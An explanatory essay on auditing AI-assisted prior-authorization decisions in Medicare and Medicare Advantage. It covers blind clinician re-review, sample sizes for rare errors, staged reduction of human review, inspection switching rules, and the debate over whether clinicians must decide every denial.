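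The inspector general estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. That is about 1,600 denials in one week, or roughly 85,000 a year at the same pace.

In many of these cases, the plan had applied criteria that are not in Medicare's rules. In others, it had asked for unnecessary documents. One plan denied Botox for a patient with incontinence, saying it lacked information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, but the doctor had sent those records with the request.

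Insurers and hospitals drew opposite conclusions from the findings. HFMA's *Medical Necessity* (2022) quotes the American Hospital Association, which said they confirmed that some insurers' policies do harm, and the Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, which emphasized that nearly 9 in 10 denials followed the rules. Part of the difference is the choice of denominator. Plans denied about 5% of requests in 2018, so if 13.3% of denials were wrongful, only about 0.7% of all requests were wrongly denied, but more than one in eight denied requests met the rules.

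The re-review also gives a rough estimate of how often plans correct wrongful denials. Within three months, plans had reversed about a fifth of the wrongful denials (2.8% of all denials). That is far below the 85% needed to make wrongful denials unprofitable in the earlier WISeR example, though reversals may be more common in WISeR.

The method may have underestimated wrongful denials. If the first physician thought the service unnecessary and didn't ask for advice, the inspector general counted the denial as correct without convening the panel. Two more physicians therefore reviewed the first physician's mistakes when they favored the patient, but usually not when they went against the patient. The reviewers also knew that they were looking at denials, and the coding experts read the plan's reasons, which could have swayed them in either direction.

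The study did not sample approvals, so it can't be used to estimate how many were wrong. It also can't show how accurate today's AI tools are, because its denials date from 2019, before insurers had modern language models and before the 2024 limits on plans' own criteria. The inspector general's newer reports on nursing facilities and long-term care hospitals use more recent data, but they contain counts of denials and appeals and don't appear to include a re-review of the files. CMS examines samples of denials when it audits Medicare Advantage plans, but according to the 2022 report, CMS did not calculate an error rate from them. The 2019 sample therefore still seems to provide the best public estimate of how often denials are wrong.

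### Designing a better audit

For a better audit, the payer should save a copy of the case file when it makes the final decision, along with the criteria in force, the software's output and the decision itself. Otherwise, auditors may judge the case using a document that arrived later or a policy that has since changed.

An outside organization should then draw separate random samples of denials and approvals. In the earlier example, a payer received 10,000 requests a month and denied 12% of them. A single random sample of 300 requests would contain only about 36 denials, too few for a useful estimate. The auditors should also separate automatic approvals from approvals by staff.

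Two clinicians with relevant expertise would then decide each case without seeing the software's output, the payer's original decision or each other's answers. The files should include the original records but not the AI's summary, and the auditors should mix approvals with denials so that the clinicians can't guess what the payer decided.

Someone who has seen the AI's answer can't provide an independent check on it, because the answer may have changed their own. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed denials are wrong, and that reviewers who see the proposals catch 46 of the mistakes. If the payer treats the reviewers' decisions as correct, it will calculate an error rate of 4.6% instead of 10%. The calculated rate will be even lower if the reviewers defer to the AI more often, and it will be zero if they accept every proposal.

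When the two clinicians disagree, a third should settle the case without knowing which answer matches the payer's. The auditors should still publish the number of disagreements. For example, both clinicians might approve 24 of 300 denied requests and disagree about another 30, of which the third clinician approves 12. The estimated rate of wrongful denials is then 12%, but it could range from 8%, if none of the disputed denials were wrongful, to 18%, if all of them were. If most of the disagreements concern one vague criterion, rewriting that criterion may help more than improving the software.

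The software's error rate can differ from that of the whole process, so the audit should measure both. If the software wrongly proposed 45 of 300 denials and the payer's clinicians corrected 15 of those, 30 wrongful denials reached patients. To measure both rates, the auditors need to sample proposed denials, including those that clinicians reversed. Planted test cases can't replace this sample, because the payer chooses which mistakes to plant.

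A single accuracy figure can be misleading because errors may be much more common among denials than approvals. If 10% of the payer's 1,200 monthly denials and 1% of its 8,800 approvals are wrong, it makes 208 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and is about 98% accurate overall.

The auditors should also report results by service and patient group. HHS OIG found that Medicare Advantage companies and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, but only 11% of other requests. The gap might be justified if nursing home residents met the criteria less often. A blind re-review of denials and approvals in both groups could show whether it was.

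A large payer can afford this kind of audit. At 20 minutes per review, two clinicians would need 400 hours between them to decide 300 denials and 300 approvals. If they disagreed on 10% of the cases, a third clinician would need another 20 hours. At $100 an hour, the audit would cost about $42,000. A payer that processes 10,000 requests a month could reasonably do this every quarter, though perhaps not every month.

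### The arithmetic of rare errors

A system can still make errors even if a sample of its decisions contains none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For large samples, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

Thirty correct decisions in a row rule out only error rates above about 10%. Auditors need 300 in a row to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 for a claim that it is below 0.1%. Each error they find increases the number of cases they need.

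| Errors found | Cases needed to support an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | About 475 |
| 2 | About 630 |
| 3 | About 775 |

The auditors have to choose the sample size in advance. If they find one error in 300 cases and keep adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95% limit no longer holds.

A test that allows no errors in a sample of 300 would also often fail good software. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would make at least one mistake, and so fail, about 78% of the time. With 2,000 cases, the auditors could allow up to 12 errors, and the same tool would pass about 79% of the time. A payer that expects its software to pass should therefore pay for a larger sample.

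The rate of wrongful denials is probably above 1%, in which case the aim is to estimate it rather than to show that it is very low. If 30 of 300 sampled denials are wrong, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. That is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to show a fall from 10% to 8%.

These numbers apply to each group separately. If reviewers found no errors in a sample of 300 spread evenly over 13 services, they would have checked only about 23 cases of each, and the error rate for any one service could still be as high as 12%. To review 300 denials for each of WISeR's 13 services at each of its six companies, CMS would need 23,400 cases. Two blind reviews of each case would take about 15,600 hours and cost $1.6 million at the same hourly rate. Some services probably don't produce 300 denials a year in a state, and for those CMS could review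 every denial.

Random samples can also miss faults that affect only a few requests. HHS OIG describes a programming error that caused one insurer to deny a physical therapy bill and may have affected 163 other payment requests. If a fault affects 10 of 10,000 requests, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of missing it. Auditors should also look at unusual cases, such as a sudden run of denials for the same reason, but leave them out when calculating the error rate.

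### Tests of the tools

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends checking whether an evaluation used an appropriate reference standard and enough cases. Few published tests related to prior authorization do well on both.

The largest comparison comes from Anterior, a company that sells software for reviewing requests. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real cases under 27 coverage guidelines. The software and the nurses disagreed in about 6% of cases.

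That figure is useful because it comes from a working system, but it is hard to interpret. The nurses reviewed each case after the software did, and the paper doesn't state whether they could see its recommendation. If they could, the true error rate may be higher. If they couldn't, some of the disagreements were probably the nurses' mistakes. The 6% also combines wrongful approvals with unnecessary referrals to a person. It includes no wrongful denials, because the software can only recommend approval or referral.

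The study mainly aimed to compare error rates between groups of patients. Selvaraj and colleagues reasonably argue that approval rates are a poor measure of fairness, because medical need can differ between groups. They found differences of less than one percentage point by sex, age and type of insurance. But the smallest difference they considered important was five points, almost as large as the error rate. By that standard, an error rate of 6% in one group and 10% in another would not count as an important difference.

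Only 920 files recorded the patient's race, so the study had about a 51% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and it reports the result as inconclusive. Comparing error rates also can't reveal a bias that the nurses and the software share, because the study counts the software as correct when both wrongly refer the same patients.

The simulated cases by Chen and colleagues have a clearer answer key, since the researchers designed each case around a correct outcome and had at least one health care worker check it. Of the 75 tasks, 25 were on the payer's side. Each agent attempted every task three times. The best agent on the payer tasks averaged 41% and completed 10 of the 25 on all three attempts. Another agent completed 13 at least once but only four every time. A payer should therefore run some files through its software repeatedly to see whether the answer changes.

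An agent could fail a task without making the wrong coverage decision. Among all 5,886 failed attempts, including those on the doctor's side and in patient outreach, 35% involved poor clinical reasoning and 13% a misread policy. In another 23%, the agent never took a required final step. Invented information accounted for less than 1%. These results help developers find weaknesses, but they don't measure how often agents wrongly deny coverage.

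The scores also depended on which language model graded part of each task. When the researchers used a different model, the best overall score fell from 28% to about 22%. The study lacked a strong human baseline too, so nobody knows how many of the tasks an experienced nurse would have completed under the same rules.

Other tests measure tasks related to coverage decisions. The letters that Awan and Raza tested scored above 97% on average across 45 scenarios, but a well-written request doesn't show whether software can judge one. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) includes a benchmark for predicting the outcome of appeals and suggests that regulators could use such predictions for oversight. The predictions might help find suspicious denials, but appeals data contain little evidence about patients who never appeal.

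The 2023 study of surgery for a narrowed spinal canal, which CMS cited before launching WISeR, is now mostly of historical interest. It measured agreement with physicians about whether to operate, so it doesn't give a rate of wrongful denials either.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tests whether a language model follows the written criteria or copies past decisions. The researchers give the model a request, the criteria and several past cases. They keep the facts of the past cases the same but label them all as approved or all as denied, and measure how much the approval rate changes. The reference answers come from the researchers' reading of the rules or from another language model, not from a panel of clinicians. A payer could improve on this by using real files that clinicians had reviewed blind. If the software approved 70% of the requests when the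 past cases were labeled as approved and 50% when they were labeled as denied, past decisions would be affecting the results for patients whose records hadn't changed.

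## What would justify less review, and what should restore it

Once a payer has measured how often its system is wrong, it can decide whether people still need to check as much. But "less review" can mean three different changes, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The mildest change is to audit fewer automatic approvals, such as 2% of them instead of 10%. This change requires a low measured rate of wrongful approvals for the service in question. If the payer audits too few, it will mostly lose its own money, and it can audit more the next month.

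A payer could also lighten the review of proposed denials. A clinician would still decide every one, but would check only the disputed criterion against the original pages instead of reading the whole file. Wrong denials harm patients, and most patients won't appeal. The payer therefore needs to know how often the proposed denials are wrong, and how many of the wrong ones clinicians catch when they read less. It can't infer either from a low error rate among approvals.

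Letting software issue denials without a clinician is the most drastic change. To justify it, a payer would have to show that clinicians with enough time and the full record would correct almost none of the software's denials. Even then, many laws forbid it when the denial concerns medical necessity. But CMS already lets companies in WISeR dismiss some requests without a clinician, such as those that duplicate an earlier request or lack a valid Medicare number. Nobody reviews dismissed requests for medical necessity. Auditors should sample dismissals too, because a dismissal caused by software misreading a number can keep a patient waiting just as a denial would.

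### Four stages

A payer could reduce review one service at a time, in the four stages below. The margins and periods are suggestions, because no law sets them.

| Stage | What happens | Test for entering it | Minimum period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff decide every case, and the software records an answer that they don't see | Test requests get through the whole system | 3 months | The payer |
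| Full review | The software proposes decisions, and a person checks every approval and denial | The software's error rates are at most 2 points above the clinicians' | 3 months | The payer's medical director, after an outside audit |
| Automatic approval | The software approves clear cases and auditors sample them; clinicians fully review every proposed denial | The software's rate of wrongful approvals is at most 1 point above the clinicians' | 12 months | The payer for cheap, low-risk services; the regulator for the rest |
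| Lighter review of some denials | Clinicians check only the disputed criterion in narrow classes of denial | The software's rate of wrongful denials is no higher than the clinicians', and clinicians catch as many planted errors as they did with full review | 12 months before adding another class | The regulator |

In WISeR, CMS would take the regulator's part.

The software can't harm anyone during silent running, so this is the best time to find its mistakes. Traditional Medicare had no earlier reviewers for WISeR's software to run beside, but Innovaccer's plan to approve every Ohio request would have suited a silent run well. The software could have recorded which requests it would have denied, and clinicians could have checked those decisions before a denial kept any patient from getting an injection.

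Full review is slow and expensive, but silent running can't show how clinicians behave once they see the software's proposals. The payer needs to measure how clinicians and the software perform together before relying on them.

The entry tests compare the software with clinicians on the same cases, using blind re-review to decide who was right. Suppose that auditors re-review 300 cases and find the clinicians wrong in 18 (6%) and the software wrong in 15 (5%). The software looks slightly better, but that could be luck. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the difference between their error rates is:

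(5% − 6%) + 1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 300) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The software might therefore be as much as 2.1 points worse than the clinicians, slightly more than a two-point margin allows. If the rates were the same in 1,000 cases, that limit would be 0.7 points and the software would pass. A tool with half the clinicians' error rate would pass with 300 cases, even if the margin were zero.

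The payer has to choose the margin before seeing the results and should consider how it would affect patients. If 9,000 qualifying patients send requests each month, a margin of two percentage points on wrongful denials could allow 180 more wrongful denials a month. That may be tolerable while a person checks every decision, but it would be far too many once clinicians review less. Mello and colleagues likewise want insurers to apply the highest scrutiny to tools that could wrongly suggest a request can't be approved.

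The software should pass testing separately for each service and each large group of patients, such as nursing home residents. Some groups will be too small to test. Their requests would stay at the earlier stage, so these patients would wait longer for approvals but wouldn't be exposed to an unmeasured error rate.

Lighter review would suit a class of requests where the decision depends on a fact that a clinician can check quickly. For example, a policy might cover four injections a year, and Medicare's payment records might show that the patient has already had four. A clinician could confirm the four dates and read the doctor's letter for grounds for an exception, without reading the rest of the chart. A class such as "all spinal injections" would be much too broad, because it would include disputes about how severe the patient's pain is.

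### Switching rules from industrial inspection

Software that passes an entry test may not stay accurate. Manufacturers have a similar problem with suppliers whose quality varies, so they use switching rules, which change the amount of inspection according to recent results.

The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) contains a well-known set. The buyer draws a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects. The limit depends on the acceptable quality level, the highest average defect rate that the buyer considers satisfactory over a long series of batches. The rules are:

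- Inspection starts at the normal level.
- If two batches out of five or fewer in a row fail, the buyer must switch to tightened inspection.
- After five passes in a row, inspection returns to normal.
- After at least ten passes in a row at the normal level, with few defects in total and steady production, the buyer may switch to reduced inspection.
- A single failed batch ends reduced inspection, as does irregular or delayed production.
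- If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches by sample until the supplier has corrected the problem.

These rules make tightening compulsory and relaxing optional. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), keeps this difference, describing tightening as "automatic protection" for the consumer and leaving any reduction to "the discretion of the responsible authority". The same arrangement makes sense for prior authorization, since a payer that gains from less review has a reason to delay acknowledging problems.

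The ISO standard applies the rules separately to each producer and production process, and the Department of Defense standard applies them separately to each class of defect. A payer following both would keep separate records for each service and software version, and for wrongful denials and wrongful approvals. The Department of Defense standard lists records and administrative procedures among its uses, so the rules can apply outside factories.

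Suppose a payer issues 1,200 denials a month and auditors blindly re-review 100 of them. The limits below are hypothetical and don't come from either standard's tables. At the normal level, a month fails if the auditors find more than five wrongful denials. At the tightened level, it fails if they find more than three. At the reduced level, they re-review only 40, and the month fails if more than two are wrongful.

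The auditors find 4, 7, 3 and 6 wrongful denials in the first four months. The second and fourth months fail, so the payer moves to tightened audits. They find 4 in the fifth month, which fails under the new limit but would have passed under the old one. They find 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2 in the next five months, so the payer returns to normal audits in month 11. If it then passes ten months in a row, it can apply for reduced audits from month 21.

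The payer should adjust the clinicians' work along with the audits. At the tightened level, a second clinician could decide every proposed denial. Only services at the reduced level would be eligible for lighter review.

Unlike a buyer who returns a bad batch to the supplier, a payer can't undo the weeks that patients have already waited. When a month's sample fails, the payer should at least reopen all 1,200 denials from that month instead of correcting only the few in the sample. This would take 400 hours at 20 minutes per denial, which also gives the payer an incentive to prevent failures.

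The table shows how often a month would fail, depending on the true share of denials that are wrongful.

| True share of denials that are wrongful | Normal | Tightened | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| 6% | 56% | 86% | 43% |
| 10% | 94% | 99% | 78% |

A payer whose true rate is 2% has about an 86% chance of passing ten normal months in a row, while one whose rate is 6% has almost none. The audits catch a jump to 10% quickly, but a rise from 2% to 6% is harder to catch. After such a rise, the payer has an 88% chance of failing twice within five months, but by then it will have issued about 360 wrongful denials.

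A system can also pass enough tightened audits by luck to return to normal review before anyone has fixed the fault. *MIL-STD-1916*, another military standard, therefore requires the supplier to correct the cause as well as pass five batches before tightened inspection ends.

Monthly samples don't suit a service with only 20 denials a month. A plan that the engineer H. F. Dodge designed for continuous production would work better. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan in which the inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction, and returns to checking every item after finding one defect. If the set number were 50, software whose denials were wrong 10% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance of making no errors in any given run of 50. But software with a 2% error rate would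 have only a 36% chance, so a payer might spend many months checking every denial of a rare service.

### Events that should restore full review

Since audits can take months to detect a moderate rise in errors, some events should return a service to full review immediately. The service would stay under full review until the software passed the entry tests again.

A new model version is the clearest reason to restore review. The payer should also restore it after a change to the model's instructions or confidence threshold, or an update from an outside company that supplies the underlying language model. The payer can shorten this period of restored review by keeping several hundred audited files and running both the old and new versions on them. If the versions disagree on 12 of 300 files, clinicians can start with those 12. The payer should still run the new version on current requests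 before letting it decide any, since old files can't contain new kinds of request.

A change in coverage criteria, or in the decisions the software has to make, should restore review of the affected services. On April 6, 2026, CMS changed WISeR to allow partial affirmations, which approve some of the billing codes in a request and refuse others. Software that had only approved or referred whole requests would have had no record of making these decisions correctly.

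A shift in the mix of cases is harder to notice because the software and rules stay the same, but it can more than double a tool's error rate, as in the earlier therapy-history example. The payer can track simple features of its requests, such as the share that arrive by fax, the share from doctors new to the system and the average file length. It should set a limit for each in advance. Adding a state would count as a shift regardless of these limits.

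A surge in denials is easy to detect. If a payer receives 10,000 similar requests a month and normally denies 12%, chance alone would rarely push the number of denials above about 1,300. A higher count doesn't prove that the additional denials are wrong, since more of the requests may have deserved denial, but it is a good reason to have clinicians review denials before they are sent. A new program has no normal rate, so the payer or regulator has to set an expected one before launch. Hanson describes a March 17 letter in which CMS first questioned Virtix's "denial patterns", more than ten weeks after WISeR began. A limit set before launch would have made it unnecessary to wait for doctors to complain.

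One failed audit should end lighter review, just as one failed batch ends reduced inspection. The military rule about delayed production is also worth copying, because reviewers with a backlog are likely to rush. A growing queue should therefore stop any further reduction in review. Under such a rule, the 459 late decision letters in New Jersey would have ruled out lighter review there.

A payer can restore full review only if it has enough staff. In the earlier workload example, review took 557 hours a month when the payer approved 85% of requests automatically, compared with 1,300 hours when staff decided every request. Returning to full review would therefore require about 743 more hours a month, or roughly five full-time staff. A payer that has let those staff go will create a backlog if it restores full review. It should keep trained reviewers on call, and for low-risk services it should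 approve requests that it can't review in time. Some of those approvals would be wrong, but it is fair for the payer to bear that loss because it cut its staff too far.

### Medicare's exemption for reliable doctors

Medicare already reduces review based on a measured record, but it measures the doctor's record rather than the AI system's. WISeR's exemption, often called a gold card, frees a doctor from both prior authorization and review before payment. To earn it, a doctor must submit at least 10 requests during an assessment period of up to a year, and the company must affirm at least 90% of them.

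CMS reasons that a doctor with this record understands the requirements, and that a perfect score should not be required because some errors are sporadic or outside the doctor's control. The exemption lasts at least a year. Each year, the company can request records for at most 10 claims to check that the doctor still follows the rules. CMS also checks that exempt doctors are in good standing.

Companies may set the exemption threshold below 90% but not above it. The limit matters because companies have a financial reason to keep the threshold high, since they can't earn a payment by denying an exempt doctor's request. In Washington, Virtix chose 80% for 2026 and will raise it to 90% on January 1, 2027. Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program* (2026) lists 13 clinicians whose exemptions began in July and 53 more whose exemptions began in October.

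In Texas, Cohere requires a 90% approval rate, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6*. That could be hard to reach, since only 62% of requests there were approved at the initial review, according to early data reported in National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). In Washington, Virtix counts only the last submission of each request, so its score partly measures persistence, because a doctor can still qualify by resubmitting until the company agrees.

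The exemption is a useful precedent because CMS published the threshold in advance, reduced review while accepting that some errors would remain, and kept a way to check later cases and withdraw the exemption. A regulator could take the same approach to software.

But the evidence it requires is weak. A doctor whose requests deserve approval only 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. Checking ten claims a year isn't much better. If 20% of an exempt doctor's claims broke the rules, at least nine of the ten would still pass 38% of the time. The score also pools all the services, so a doctor could earn the exemption on spinal injections and use it for implanted nerve stimulators.

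These weaknesses are tolerable because an undeserved exemption leads to wrongful approvals, and Medicare can recover the money for those it finds. The same standard would be dangerous for denials. If a payer could stop reviewing its software's denials because 90% of them were correct, 120 of its 1,200 denials each month could be wrongful. Companies must also give doctors at least 60 days' notice before removing an exemption. At that rate of error, two months' notice before restoring review of the software would allow another 240 wrongful denials.

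The affirmation rate doesn't measure accuracy either, because the company makes the decisions that determine it. If its software wrongly denies a careful doctor's requests, that doctor won't qualify.

### Whether a clinician must always decide denials

Even with good evidence, people disagree about whether clinicians should ever stop deciding denials. A hypothetical tool with half the clinicians' error rate helps show where the disagreement lies.

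Suppose a payer has 2,000 difficult requests and 1,000 of the patients qualify. Hurried clinicians deciding alone would wrongly deny 60 of those patients, and the tool would wrongly deny 30. Both would correctly deny everyone who doesn't qualify. Each file takes a clinician 20 minutes. The hours below don't include audits.

| How the payer decides | Wrongful denials | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
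| Clinicians decide alone | 60 | 667 |
| The tool decides alone | 30 | 0 |
| Clinicians check the tool's proposed denials and catch 10% of the wrong ones | 27 | 343 |
| Clinicians check the tool's proposed denials and catch half of the wrong ones | 15 | 343 |
| The payer denies only if the tool and a clinician who hasn't seen its answer agree | 2 to 30 | 343 |

The last row depends on how often the tool and the clinician misjudge the same patients. About two patients are misjudged by both if the mistakes are unrelated, and all 30 are if the clinician misjudges every patient that the tool does.

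Mello and colleagues are among the clearest advocates of human decisions. They want a thorough human review before any denial, and MACPAC's commissioners took a similar position on Medicaid.

Part of the case for this position is about accountability rather than error rates. The patient's doctor should be able to reach a person who can reconsider the denial and who could lose a license for issuing it carelessly. Naming one medical director to answer for thousands of automatic denials would help only the patients who complained. Average error rates also don't show who is harmed. The tool's 30 mistakes might all affect patients who did their therapy at home, while the clinicians' 60 might be spread across all patients.

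With this tool, the number of wrongful denials depends on the clinician's role. If clinicians decided the difficult cases without the tool, twice as many patients would be wrongly denied, although the thorough reviews that Mello and colleagues want should produce fewer than 60 mistakes. If the payer denied a request only when both the clinician and the tool supported denial, it would wrongly deny no more patients than the tool alone, and probably far fewer. The clinician could still decide without seeing the AI's output, as Mello and colleagues propose, and the payer could then use that output only to prevent denials. Mello and colleagues also write that AI may be unsuitable for some tasks "until the technology improves", so they may intend the restriction to be temporary.

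Basing the amount of review on measured error is standard in manufacturing, where ISO and the Department of Defense build it into their rules. CMS applies the same principle to doctors through the exemption. It appeals because clinicians' time is scarce, and time spent confirming a correct denial can't be spent on a patient who was wrongly refused.

Even if the error rate halved, the payer would need to know where the remaining mistakes are before deciding where to cut review. Suppose that 24 of the tool's 30 wrongful denials are among the 500 proposed denials with the lowest confidence. Clinicians could spend 40 minutes on each of those, for a total of 333 hours. If they caught half of the mistakes, they would prevent 12 wrongful denials. A rushed review of all 1,030 proposed denials that caught 10% of the mistakes would take about as long and prevent only three. Checking each of the other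 530 for two minutes would add about 18 hours and keep a clinician responsible for every denial. A new fault could still appear among the cases the payer considers safe, so the audits have to include them.

Nobody prominent in the prior-authorization debate seems to have argued publicly for replacing case-by-case review of denials with audits. The closest is perhaps MACPAC's interviewee who thought AI might overtake clinicians. Still, the argument deserves an answer. If hurried reviewers catch only three of 30 wrongful denials in 343 hours, each catch takes about 114 hours and costs $11,400 at $100 an hour. Their signatures may also make a bad system look safe, which is Green's objection to human oversight in general. Auditors could use the same hours to find the fault behind many of the 30 mistakes and have the company correct it, whereas the software may repeat a mistake the day after a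 reviewer catches it.

However, audits alone would not help most of the patients who are wrongly denied now. A random sample of 300 of the 1,030 denials would include about nine of the 30 wrongful ones, and auditors would find those only after the payer had refused care. Case-by-case review also looks much better if reviewers are less hurried. If they catch half of the mistakes in the same 343 hours, review costs about $2,300 for each patient it helps, less than half the price of a $5,000 procedure.

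Being twice as accurate as hurried clinicians is not enough to justify letting a tool deny requests without clinician review. The payer would also have to show that clinicians who had enough time and the full record, and who had not seen the tool's answer, still caught almost none of its mistakes. If the payer showed this, accountability would be the main remaining reason to keep clinician review, and legislators rather than payers should decide whether that reason was sufficient.
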